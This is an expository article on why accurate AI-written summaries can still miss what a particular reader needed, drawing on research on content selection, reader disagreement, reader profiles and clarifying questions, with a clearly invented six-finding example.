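# Accurate summaries that miss what the reader cared about

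## How a summary can be accurate and still fail its reader

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to shorten a text while keeping what matters in it. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for decades most of their programs copied whole sentences from the source. The large language models behind today's chatbots write new text instead, and people use them to summarise scientific papers, meeting transcripts and medical records. *Automatic summarising* (Spärck Jones, 1998) defines a summary as a text reduced "by selection and/or generalisation on what is important in the source". But what is important depends on the reader, so a model asked for the top three insights of a long report can return three true, well-written points and still miss the one the reader wanted.

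In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tested a tool that summarises patients' notes inside the electronic record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) sorted the physicians' written comments on 147 summaries. They counted 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints of missing information and only five reports of invented or erroneous content. One physician would have liked the summary to mention that the patient was being evaluated for a kidney transplant, which was recorded in one of the notes the model received. Some of the other omissions may have occurred because the tool, which ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, could handle only 8,192 tokens (roughly, word fragments) at a time, so some notes never reached the model. Kahl and colleagues partly blame the tool's single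 fixed prompt, since six of the physicians worked in emergency medicine and four in primary care, and physicians in the two specialties look for different things in a chart.

### The failure and its neighbours

A summary fails in this narrow sense when the source supports every statement in it and it follows every explicit instruction in the request, but it leaves out something from the source that the reader would have preferred to something it included. The reader is the person the summary is for, who may not resemble the people whose judgments trained the model.

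Every summary leaves out most of its source, and readers want it to. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters noted missing laboratory tests, history and examination findings that the receiving team could have used, but they also often praised the summaries for dropping unimportant parts of the conversation. Both the praise and the complaints concern content selection, the step, explicit or not, in which a summariser decides what to keep. Salience is the importance that a person gives to a piece of information, or that a model's choices imply.

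A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies a strict version of this standard to each sentence, requiring every factual claim to have direct support in the source or follow trivially from it. Researchers call an unsupported statement a hallucination, and *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes two kinds. Extrinsic hallucinations add material from outside the source, while intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent the source's own material.

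Omission can also distort, which makes it a little hard to separate inaccurate summaries from accurate ones that fail their reader. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about a counted share of patients restated as a claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, all models from early 2025 or before, overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. The Claude models did so least. Often only a qualifier was missing, but dropping it makes a claim broader than the one in the source, so the summary is no longer faithful. In the failure defined above, every sentence that remains is accurate.

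In the same experiment, 20 of 100 medical abstracts stated a generalised conclusion. Given a plain request for a summary, ChatGPT-4o stated one in 65 of its summaries; given a prompt that explicitly told it to avoid inaccuracies, it did so in 80. In the second case, the output went against the user's instruction. But a summary can also fail a person who types "top three insights" and receives three insights, even though the model did what they asked. Their request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to decide which answer would serve them. What they wanted but didn't say is a latent preference.

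Researchers measure omissions too, usually as completeness. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, with only a bare instruction to summarise. It scored faithfulness as the share of a summary's facts that the conversation supports, and completeness as the share of a list of key facts that the summary covers. The denominators differ, so a summary containing only one true, trivial fact would score 100% on faithfulness and could score 0% on completeness. GPT-5 scored 96.4% on faithfulness and 81.7% on completeness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.0% and 70.4% overall, and 97.7% and 61.6% on meetings. Newer models may well do better.

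Even a perfect completeness score would not rule out this failure. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, produced the list of key facts, four of the paper's authors decided the doubtful items, and nobody had a particular reader in mind. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, varied the list by type of text, so that recommendations and financial information count in a government report, and price and time in a booking conversation. They based most of these categories on what human-written summaries of each type tended to contain, but a given reader may want something else.

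### Six findings, three readers

Suppose a report contains six true findings, and three people who will read a summary of it score each finding from 0 to 10 for its value to them. The numbers are invented.

| Finding | Finance officer | Engineer | Lawyer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. General growth | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| B. Timeline | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| C. Staffing | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 |
| D. Breached loan condition | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4.7 |
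| E. Failed pump test | 1 | 10 | 3 | 4.7 |
| F. Contract clause | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4.7 |

Without knowing which of these people is reading, a summariser with room for three findings might choose A, B and C, which have the highest means. Together they are worth 16 points to the finance officer and 17 each to the engineer and the lawyer. If the readers chose for themselves, the finance officer would take D, A and either B or C, for 21 points; the engineer would take E, A and B, for 22; and the lawyer would take F, A and C, also for 22. So the summary gives each reader about three quarters of the points they could have had, and leaves out the finding they valued most.

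Given what the summariser knew, the selection was not a mistake, because no other set of three findings has a higher total across the three readers. A summary made of each reader's favourite finding (D, E and F) is worth 13, 13 and 16 points, less for each reader than the bland summary. The loss comes from using one summary for three people. Swapping in one finding would give each reader their own best set and five more points, but each reader needs a different finding.

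The example assumes that values add up, which makes A, B and C look more useful than they are. If the finance officer has to act on the breached loan condition this week, she would hardly accept that growth, timeline and staffing were three quarters of what she needed.

Two standard measures quantify how far such people agree. Rank correlation, or Spearman's rho, compares two orderings and runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to -1 (reversed). It is about -0.51 for the finance officer and the engineer, -0.22 for the engineer and the lawyer, and -0.13 for the finance officer and the lawyer. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of judges and corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the table above, with disagreement measured in squared differences, alpha is about -0.37,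 which is worse than chance.

Published alphas depend on what the judges had to decide, so they need careful reading. Min and colleagues' annotators reached 0.79 on whether a summary conveyed a given key fact, and 0.58 on whether its sentences contained errors. Neither figure measures whether they would have picked the same facts as key. In the six-finding example, the problem comes entirely from that kind of disagreement. If all three readers had given the loan breach a 10, it would have been among the findings with the highest means.

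### What a summary is for

The idea that a summary can only be judged against its purpose is much older than language models. Spärck Jones set it out in her 1998 position paper, where she sorted the influences on a summary into input, purpose and output factors.

Input factors describe the source: its structure, length, language and genre, the knowledge expected of its readers, and whether it is one text or several. Output factors describe the summary: how much of the important content it covers, how it is laid out, and whether it reports what the source says, only indicates the topics, or evaluates the source. Purpose factors, which she considered most important, are the situation (who will use the summary, when and for what, as far as this is known in advance), the audience (whose knowledge and interests may differ from those of the source's own readers) and the use. A summary might help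 someone decide whether to read the source, replace the source, or remind someone of what they have already read.

One of her illustrations is a service that sends public librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. The librarians may have no ready access to the review itself, so the summary has to stand in for it. Their backgrounds vary a good deal, so the summary can't assume specialist knowledge. She therefore concluded that it should be plain running text that indicates which aspects of the book the reviewer considered and what attitude the reviewer took. By the same reasoning, the test of the service is whether librarians reach the same decisions from the summaries as they would from the full reviews. Checking whether a summary includes the review's key concepts is only a rough substitute, because somebody must first decide which concepts are key.

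She therefore dismissed the general-purpose summary as an *ignis fatuus*, an illusory goal, and wrote that "it is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for."

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and she conceded some of its difficulties. The factors are hard to define precisely, and nobody can fully specify a summary's purpose because people make summaries for future use. One might also object that a scientific paper's abstract does well enough with no stated purpose. She answered that such an abstract relies on the unstated assumption that its readers know about as much as the paper's readers do. That seems right, and it also explains why a general summary will work if its readers are alike in the respects that matter.

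*Automatic summarising* (Spärck Jones, 2007), a review of the following decade's research, found that systems were still poorly motivated in relation to these factors. It also called the instruction to mark a source's important content "unavoidably vague", which is equally true of a request for the top three insights.

Thirteen years later ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020), in *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?*, found that the purpose of a summary still got little attention. They surveyed 82 students at Dutch universities about ready-made summaries they had used or could imagine using. The students described many uses, whereas research had concentrated on giving an overview, and the summaries they described tended to require a lot of prior knowledge. We can learn little about lawyers or engineers from students' reports of their own study habits, but the standard overview did not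 match these students' needs.

### Letting the reader ask

Part of the field responded to the problem by building systems that take a question. Zhuge (2015), in *Dimensionality on Summarization*, contrasts generic summarisers, which pick out important content without considering the user, with query-focused ones, which respond to the user's query. A finance officer who asks what in the report affects the company's loans should get finding D from any competent query-focused system. But she has to know to ask about loans, and people often request a summary because they do not know what is in the document.

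A query tends to name a topic without saying what the reader means to do with it. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, imagine a biomedical researcher and a family physician with the same new paper on mRNA vaccines. The researcher may need the methods and statistical results, while the physician may need the clinical implications and contraindications. A short query is unlikely to show which of them is asking, so a fluent, accurate and faithful summary can still leave out what the reader needed. Cachola and colleagues use the term "information satisfaction" for how well a summary meets the need that sent the reader to the source. They propose adding a reader profile (often called a persona), which briefly describes the person's role and expertise. A sufficiently detailed query would serve the same purpose, but people rarely write one.

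Zhuge goes further by saying that no best summary exists, because a summary that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. The six findings support the weaker claim that no summary is best for more than one of the three readers. The finance officer has two equally good best summaries, and the other two readers have one each.

### Competing explanations

A capable model might give the finance officer A, B and C for several reasons. The simplest explanation is that her request didn't say who she was or what she was looking for, and that the model would have included the loan breach if it had. Another is that developers train models on many people's comparisons of outputs as if they came from one person, which pushes the model towards an average reader. Models may also have their own ranking of importance, which a description of the reader changes only a little. Finally, her preference may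 be the wrong target, since it may change from one day to the next, and the finding she would pick may not be the one she most needs if the failed pump test is what eventually ruins the company.

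## How far readers differ over what matters

The three readers in the six-finding example had a fixed score for every finding, so all of their disagreement reflected real differences in what mattered to them. Actual people's summaries also differ because of purpose and chance. A finance officer may want one thing from a report when she is checking a loan agreement and another when she is preparing for a staff meeting. She may also choose differently on two occasions when neither she nor her purpose has changed, and that inconsistency is noise. A model could adapt to her job or purpose if it were given that information, but no description of her would help it predict an arbitrary choice. So if most of the disagreement between readers were noise, a better summariser would have much less to gain.

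### People choosing sentences

Early researchers could easily count disagreements because summaries were then usually extracts, sets of sentences or paragraphs copied from the source. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, compared people's choices with those of programs that picked sentences containing frequent words. The people's choices differed from one another less than chance would predict, but considerably more than the programs' choices did.

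*Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) reports early work in which six judges each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. All six agreed on an average of only 1.6 of the 20 sentences per article, or 8%. The judges matched their own earlier choices only 55% of the time.

The 8% is the share of sentences that all six people chose, while the 55% compares one person's choices on two occasions, so comparing the figures doesn't show that most of the disagreement lies between people. If each of the other five judges had an independent 60% chance of picking any sentence that one judge had picked, all five would agree with her on about 8% of her sentences (0.6 to the fifth power). On that assumption, two different people would agree slightly more often than one person agreed with herself. The real figure for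 two people was probably below 60%, because some sentences are more popular than others, but we can't work out from the 8% how far below.

Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, found that people choosing sentences to represent an article agreed little with each other or with their own earlier choices. He suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. If so, someone who chooses different sentences the second time may not have changed her mind about what matters in the article.

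In 1997 Mitra, Singhal and Buckley's *Automatic Text Summarization by Paragraph Extraction* compared two people's extracts of each of 50 encyclopedia articles. Each person was asked to mark the most important fifth of the paragraphs, with a minimum of five. The two extracts overlapped by 46% on average, but some overlap would occur by chance. Extracts made of the opening paragraph plus others drawn at random overlapped with a person's extract by about 31%, averaging the paper's figures for the more similar and the less similar of the two people. The overlap between people was therefore only a little over a fifth of the way from that baseline to complete agreement.

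Still, the two people agreed with each other more than the programs agreed with them. Mitra and colleagues concluded that their best programs did as well as a person, at about 46%, but they got that figure by comparing each program with whichever person it resembled more. No program averaged more than 39% across both people.

Mitra and colleagues attribute the low agreement between people to the length limit. Their readers marked more paragraphs than the limit allowed and then had to cut some, and the choice was often hard enough to be partly arbitrary. If they are right, people may agree on the paragraphs that clearly belong and differ over which ones should fill the last few places.

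### Counting facts instead of sentences

Measuring agreement by the overlap between extracts can also make people look further apart than they are. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) point out in *The Pyramid Method* that two different sentences may contain much of the same information, and a person who needs only one of them will leave the other out. Comparing facts instead of sentences avoids this problem.

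Nenkova and Passonneau's 2004 paper, *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, introduced the pyramid method, which makes such a comparison. Several people write their own summaries of the same material. An annotator then looks for sentences with similar content and splits them into content units, each a piece of information no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of writers who included it. In one example, four people summarised news reports about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote, in different words, that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three dated the indictment to 1991, so the date has a weight of 3. Units of equal weight form a tier, and the tiers form a pyramid because usually few units have high weights and many have low ones.

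To score a new summary, the annotator adds up the weights of its units, counting zero for any unit that none of the writers included. The pyramid score is

P = D / Max

where D is that total and Max is the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose that a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best summary with four units contains both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, for a total of 14. There are six ways to choose those two, so the method allows for six equally good summaries. A summary whose units weigh 4, 3, 1 and 0 scores 8/14, or 0.57.

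The same count works for the six invented findings. Each reader writes down the three findings they value most. The finance officer values B and C equally, and here she chooses B.

| Finding | Finance officer | Engineer | Lawyer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. General growth | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| B. Timeline | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| C. Staffing | | | ✓ | 1 |
| D. Breached loan condition | ✓ | | | 1 |
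| E. Failed pump test | | ✓ | | 1 |
| F. Contract clause | | | ✓ | 1 |

The readers share one finding, or two if we are lenient, and each of the other four was wanted by only one reader. The highest possible total for three findings is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The bland summary made of A, B and C reaches it, so its pyramid score is 1. Replacing C with D would leave the score the same, although the finance officer would be much better off. The method measures how well a summary matches what people in general tend to include, so this isn't really a defect. But a high pyramid score, like a high completeness score, is weak evidence that a summary served any particular reader.

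### A stable core and a growing tail

Real pyramids have the same shape. In the 100-word summaries of sets of news articles that Nenkova and Passonneau studied, four writers produced about 34 to 40 distinct units between them, and ten writers produced about 60. So each writer after the fourth added, on average, roughly four facts that no earlier writer had mentioned. Van Halteren and Teufel, in *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, collected 50 people's summaries of a single text. Nenkova and Passonneau report that these contained 256 distinct units, although the two teams defined their units differently.

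Probably little of this tail comes from annotators failing to recognise the same fact in two different wordings. Nenkova and Passonneau's two annotations of one set of summaries agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. Teufel and van Halteren, in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, also found their similar procedure highly reproducible.

Writers agree more on the most important content than on the rest, but it takes several writers' summaries to identify that content. Nenkova and colleagues describe a summary that scored anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on whose summary it was compared with. When they ranked five summaries using one writer's summary as the standard, the average rank correlation with the ranking based on nine writers was only 0.41. With four writers, it was 0.87. They concluded that four or five writers were enough for this material.

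When only a few people summarize a text, a fact that many people would include can look like one person's interest. The failed negotiations between Philippine Airlines and Cathay Pacific, and the president's role in ending a shutdown, had fairly low weights when the weights came from three people's summaries of reports on the airline's crisis. With nine people's summaries, those facts were among the most heavily weighted, and the score of another person's summary that omitted them fell from 0.76 to 0.52.

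The shape of the pyramid can't settle how much of the tail is noise. Suppose a text has 40 minor facts, and a group of identical writers each include any given one at random, independently, with a probability of 10%. Four writers would mention about 14 of the 40 facts on average, and about 12 of those would each be mentioned by only one writer. Ten writers would mention about 26. The tail is long and grows with every writer, even though they all want the same things.

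Real writers surely aren't identical, and Nenkova and Passonneau thought there was no single correct account of a text's content, because people differ in knowledge and goals. But a long tail of points that few summaries include would appear whether or not they were right. Because a different person wrote each summary of a given set of articles, we also can't tell from their data whether a writer's choices reflected her lasting interests or just what she happened to choose that day.

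### Newspaper readers and their own summaries

The writers in those experiments wrote general summaries. In *PersonalSum*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary readers to summarise news articles according to their own preferences and interests. They recruited fluent Norwegian speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each reader wrote at least 50 words about an article, marked the sentences that the summary drew on and answered a multiple-choice question to check their understanding. Only 668 of the 1,395 submissions in the first round met the standard. The final collection contains 1,099 summaries of 441 articles by 39 readers. For comparison, GPT-4 wrote a general summary of each article, and students corrected its language and facts without changing its focus.

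GPT-4 drew heavily on the first fifth of the articles, while the readers drew fairly evenly on all parts. This is good evidence that the model's summaries had a different focus from the readers'. But it doesn't show that the readers differed from one another, since they might all have wanted the same fact from the middle of the article.

The evidence that readers differ is weaker than it first appears. At least two readers summarized each of 389 articles. For 353 of these (91%), the readers drew on different parts of the article, and for the other 36 they marked different sentences within the same parts. But any mismatch in the parts used counts as a difference, and two people who each drew on two of the five parts at random would differ 90% of the time. The 91% figure is therefore compatible with readers having strong individual tastes or none.

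Zhang and colleagues noticed that readers kept many details that expert writers and journalists often ignore. They thought this reasonable, because professionals choose what will serve the general public. But they were commenting on individual cases, and their comparison summaries came from GPT-4 rather than journalists, so we don't know how often a professional would cut a reader's favourite detail.

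If readers' choices were entirely arbitrary, a reader's earlier summaries would not help predict the next one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving several models some of a reader's earlier summaries and measuring how closely the model's new summary matched the reader's own. They used ROUGE-1, a score for shared words that runs up to 100. With two earlier summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 37.9 to at most 38.4. They then collected summaries of 72 more articles, arranged so that the articles each reader saw together had several names in common. On these articles, five earlier summaries raised the score from 37.6 to as much as 40.2.

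So something about a reader does seem to carry over from one article to the next, especially when the articles are related. However, the gains are small, the models are old, and some of the improvement may come from imitating the length and style of handwritten summaries. A useful control would be to give the model a different reader's earlier summaries, which would show the general style without revealing this reader's interests.

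More examples did not always help, and ten worked less well than two. Zhang and colleagues suspected that readers read closely and picked out details when an article interested them, but otherwise tended to look only at the beginning or the end and write something general. The readers could not choose their articles, so they must have been given ones that didn't interest them fairly often. If this explanation is right, a reader could look inconsistent from one article to the next but be quite predictable once you knew which articles interested them.

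### One person with several purposes

Ghodratnama, Zakershahrak and Sobhanmanesh (2020), in *Adaptive Summaries*, argue that what counts as important varies even for one person, according to need, time and knowledge. Their example is a researcher new to summarisation who first wants a definition. Once a summary has given her one, she wants the next to describe what kinds of summarisation exist.

This is plausible, but Ghodratnama and colleagues assumed it rather than testing it. Their system lets users accept or reject concepts and weight each one, but they evaluated it with simulated users. Simulated users can show that the system responds to feedback, but not how much a real person's priorities change between tasks. To find that out, someone would have to give the same people the same document for different tasks.

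### The case for shared importance

Even so, readers may mostly agree about what is important. Four or five writers were enough to produce a stable ranking of summaries, which would be surprising if everyone wanted something different. Passonneau and Nenkova also cite work by Jing and colleagues, who found that people summarizing a single document agreed well when the summary had to be very short, and less well when it could be longer. A list of the top three insights is a very short summary, so perhaps most readers would choose the same three, and the many points that only a few would pick matter only to people who have room for thirty.

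That argument is fairly strong for readers who resemble each other. Six of the ten writers for each of Nenkova and Passonneau's sets were students with good verbal skills, and all ten had the same instructions. None of them was reading to make a decision, such as whether to call in a loan. They may have agreed because they imagined much the same general reader, so their agreement gives little reason to think that a finance officer and an engineer would choose the same three findings.

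Maxime Peyrard's formal model of 2019 makes the idea of shared importance precise. It treats a text as a distribution over units of information, so that each unit has a share of the whole. A good summary in this model has low redundancy, meaning that it doesn't spend its length repeating a few units. It also has high relevance, because it favours units that are prominent in the source, and high informativeness, because it favours units that are rare in the reader's background knowledge. The ideal share of each unit is proportional to

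d^α / k^β

where d is the unit's share of the source, k is its share of the background knowledge, and α and β determine how much relevance and informativeness count.

The ideal summary depends on the reader's background knowledge, k, which differs from person to person. Suppose α and β are 1, and general growth takes up 30% of a report and the breached loan condition 10%. Both get a value of 1 for a reader whose background knowledge contains them in those same proportions. But a shareholder may have been reading about the company's growth all year, so that growth makes up 40% of her background knowledge and the loan breach only 2%. For her, growth gets a value of 0.75 and the breach gets 5, so the breach matters far more, even though the report and the formula are the same.

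So even a general theory of importance has to include some information about the reader, and what she already knows may not be enough. The engineer and the finance officer could know equally little about the loan breach, but only one of them has to act on it. To get different summaries for them, someone would have to adjust the background term to reflect their purposes as well as their knowledge.

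### Asking the same reader twice

The most direct way to measure noise is to have people summarise the same document for the same purpose on two occasions. Let W be the average overlap between one person's two summaries, and B the average overlap between summaries by different people. Then 1 − W is the disagreement due to noise, and W − B is the additional disagreement due to different readers. If the same people also summarise the document for another purpose, the effect of purpose is W minus the average overlap between one person's summaries for the two purposes.

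The tail would be noise if W were no higher than B among the facts outside the shared core, meaning that a person's second summary would be no more likely than a stranger's to repeat the unusual facts in her first. If W were clearly higher, at least part of the tail would come from lasting differences between readers.

We can use the 1961 figure of 55% for W, but we have no matching B. If we borrow the 46% that Mitra and colleagues found, noise accounts for 45 percentage points of disagreement and differences between people account for only nine. This estimate is unreliable because one experiment used sentences from magazine articles and the other used paragraphs from an encyclopedia, but it shows that noise could easily be the larger part.

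There is also some evidence that people are more consistent when they judge relevance to their own interests. In *The consistency of human judgments of relevance*, Resnick and Savage (1964) asked people whether documents were relevant to their general interests, and they answered consistently, apart from one unexplained anomaly. This task was probably easier than that of the 1961 judges, who had to choose 20 sentences from a document rather than judge it as a whole. But the 1961 judges also had to choose sentences that represented the article, and a person may be unsure which sentences do that even when she knows exactly what she wants to find out.

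If the two test sessions are close together, people may remember what they wrote and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. They may also leave out a fact the second time because they now know it, which would make them look less consistent. Asking them to write each summary as if they hadn't seen the document would help a little, and so would waiting a few weeks between sessions, provided their work hadn't changed in the meantime.

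Some changes also matter more than others. The finance officer might include the timeline in March and the staffing in April. That would lower W, but she would lose nothing, because she values them equally. But if the loan breach appears in both of her summaries and hardly ever in other people's, she has a real need that a general summary will miss, however much the rest of her selection varies. If she includes the breach in March but not in April, even though her job is the same and the breach is still unresolved, then more information about her would not have shown whether a model should include it.

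## The view that the request leaves out the reader

The finance officer, the engineer and the lawyer could all send the same request: "Give me the top three insights." On one view, a model that leaves out the loan breach does so only because it lacks information about the reader, not because it lacks skill.

The best argument for this view is that a skilled person would do no better. Suppose an experienced analyst finds the same request on an unsigned note. She can't learn from the report who wrote the note, however long she studies it, so she too would probably pick findings that are of some use to everyone. Knowing who wrote the note would help her much more than a course in summarising. The view also fits the hospital trial that Kahl and colleagues described, which used one fixed prompt for both emergency and primary care physicians.

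### Choosing for an unknown reader

To do as well as possible on average, a model should choose the summary s with the highest expected value:

EV(s) = Σ P(r) × V(s, r)

Here V(s, r) is the value of summary s to reader r, P(r) is the probability that r sent the request, and the sum covers everyone who might have sent it. The model can base the probabilities on the wording of the request, the document and any other information it has about the person.

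If the three readers in the six-finding example are equally likely, the bland summary (A, B and C) has the highest expected value, at (16 + 17 + 17) / 3 = 16.7 points. If the model first learns who is reading, it can give each reader the summary that is best for them, and the expected value rises to (21 + 22 + 22) / 3 = 21.7. A question that reveals who is reading is therefore worth up to 5 points, minus the burden of answering it. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information.

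Most questions reveal less. Suppose the model can only ask whether the reader works in finance. If the answer is yes, it can give the finance officer her 21 points. If the answer is no, its best choice is A, E and F, worth 18 points to the engineer and 19 to the lawyer. The average over the three readers is 19.3, so the question is worth about 2.7 points. Asking whether the reader likes bullet points is worth nothing in this example, because the answer wouldn't change which findings go in.

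Asking is also less useful when the model already has a good idea of who is reading. If there is an 80% chance that the finance officer sent the request, and a 10% chance for each of the others, the best guess is to include A, B and D, which scores 19.5 points on average. Asking would raise that only to 21.2. The loan breach belongs in the summary once the finance officer's probability passes about 41%, with the other two equally likely, so a passing mention of "our lenders" in the request might be enough to justify including it.

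Leaving aside the effort of asking, learning more about the reader never lowers the expected value for an ideal chooser, because it could always ignore the answer and pick A, B and C anyway. A real model may handle the information badly, so knowing more could make its summary worse.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a rule for when a model should interrupt its user with a question. The model estimates how much an answer would improve the outcome and asks only if the gain exceeds the effort the question demands. They tested the rule on the game of 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points on their scale of usefulness when questions demanded a lot of effort. None of these tasks involved summarising. To apply the rule to a report, a model would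 need a decent estimate of how much each finding matters to each possible reader. The six-finding example uses invented numbers for this.

### Writing more and setting controls

The easiest remedy is for the reader to add a sentence to the request. If the finance officer wrote "I'm checking whether we still comply with our loan agreements", a capable model would include the breach, and the officer could write this without knowing that the report mentions one. If the view is right, adding that sentence would gain 5 points.

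People often leave the reader out of the request. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* that users seldom recall or express every relevant preference at the start and may not be conscious of some. Another, simpler reason is probably that the finance officer is not used to explaining her job, because a colleague who summarised the report for her would already know it.

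A second remedy is to give readers a setting to adjust. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, trained three fairly small open models to follow an instruction to favour completeness, conciseness or a balance of the two. Covering more of the source's key facts tends to make a summary less concise. A model trained for general summary quality stayed concise even when told to favour completeness, whereas Liu and colleagues' version of LLaMA followed the instruction much better.

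They checked the control with five people, who each saw 20 pairs of summaries of the same document and chose the more complete one from each pair. Both summaries in a pair had the same number of sentences, so participants couldn't just pick the one with more. On average their choices matched the intended setting 85% of the time, although one person's matched only 65%.

This kind of control sets how much the model includes, but the finance officer needs it to include a particular finding, the loan breach. If she asks for three findings, she will get A, B and C. If she moves the setting towards completeness and gets four, the model has to add D, E or F, which have the same average value, so she has a one in three chance of seeing the breach. She could ask for all six, but that is close to asking for the full report. A menu offering finance, engineering and legal versions would serve her better,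 as long as its designer had anticipated who would read the summaries.

### Leaving the model to ask

If the reader doesn't volunteer the information, the model can ask for it, but first it has to detect that something is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a request can fall short. An ambiguous request can be read as posing more than one problem, while an underspecified request poses a clear problem but leaves out something needed to solve it. Underspecification usually doesn't show in the wording, as ambiguity tends to, and a model can produce a confident answer by silently filling in the missing values.

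A request for the top three insights can be both ambiguous and underspecified. It is ambiguous because "top" might mean the findings the report stresses most or the ones most useful to the person asking. Even if the second meaning is clearly intended, the request is underspecified because the model doesn't know who is asking. Huang and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that an underspecified request lacks information about the case rather than about the user's intent. A latent preference doesn't quite fit this distinction, since what the finance officer wants from a summary is surely part of her intent.

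Their experiments used problems in which they knew exactly what was missing. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In logic puzzles, the models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model identified the right pair in more than 40% of the puzzles. When the models could ask one question at a time, they often stopped too early. A poor first question did little harm if the second was good.

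Some of these results support the view that the models lack information. When Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts, the models solved the logic puzzles. They also gave Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, multiple-choice medical questions with either part or all of the patient's information. It answered 58 to 69% correctly with part of the information and 86 to 91% with all of it, depending on the set of questions. Since the model was the same, the improvement came entirely from the added information about the patient.

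Deciding what to ask, and when to stop, is a skill, so the view is stronger when a model has to answer at once than when it could have asked a question first. A logic puzzle has a single answer and a definite list of missing facts, but nobody can write such a list for a reader's interests.

### Hidden preferences and repeated drafts

Tsaknakis and colleagues directly tested the use of questions in summarising, but with simulated readers. GPT-4o played a user who had a text to summarise and, in the main version, three hidden preferences about the summary. The model under test could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each answer it wrote a new summary, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether the summary met all three preferences. If it did, the test ended in success.

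In the basic version the user only answered questions. In another version, the model showed its draft each time, and the user could either answer the question or comment on the draft. Two models took part in both:

| Texts | Model | User only answers | User can comment on drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| News | GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.67 | 0.80 |
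| Wikipedia | GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Patents | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Patents | GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Success ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 when users only answered, and from 0.80 to 1.00 when they could also comment. Tsaknakis and colleagues conclude that most models can write what a user wants once the preferences are revealed, which is what someone who blames the request would expect.

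One of the texts was a news story about Theia, a stray dog that survived being hit by a car and buried in a field. The hidden preferences were medical details over emotion, more about the fundraising, and equal attention to a similar case of a cat in Tampa, Florida. The user who only answered questions soon revealed the interest in medical details, but the model's next question was whether the tone should be clinical. The user who could comment read the second draft and asked for more about the fundraising.

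A real reader might have more trouble doing this, because she probably wouldn't know that the article mentions a cat in Tampa. When the finance officer sees a draft covering A, B and C, she can say that she works with loans, but she can't point out that the breach is missing. Tsaknakis and colleagues also doubt that ordinary users would stay as engaged as the simulated ones.

The model has read the report, so it could get round this by naming what it plans to leave out and asking whether the reader wants the loan, the pump test or the contract. Reading that question would be enough to alert the finance officer to the breach. A one-line list of omitted topics at the end of a summary might therefore provide much of the same benefit without requiring an answer.

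The success rates are hard to interpret because a model gets up to ten attempts to satisfy a judge that sometimes makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly passed 5% of inadequate summaries, independently each time, a model that never improved would still have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. We don't know the judge's error rate on summaries. When Tsaknakis and colleagues used three Claude models to check GPT-4o's judging on a related question-answering task, the majority verdict was that GPT-4o had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations. A useful control would be to let the model rewrite its summary ten times without asking anything.

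Asking also took more turns than most people would accept for a three-bullet summary. With users who only answered questions, the two models in the table needed about four to six and a half turns on average, counting each failure as ten turns.

The models in this benchmark are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may ask better questions. The older models' mistakes are still informative, because they were partly failures to use what the user had told them. In the question-answering task, the most common errors were forgetting or contradicting a preference later in the conversation and applying it only partially in the final answer.

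### Real readers and their profiles

A system that keeps a reader profile can avoid asking the same questions each time. Cachola and colleagues, who tested profiles with real readers, argue that a person's role and expertise change little between requests, so the reader can describe them once and the system can reuse the description.

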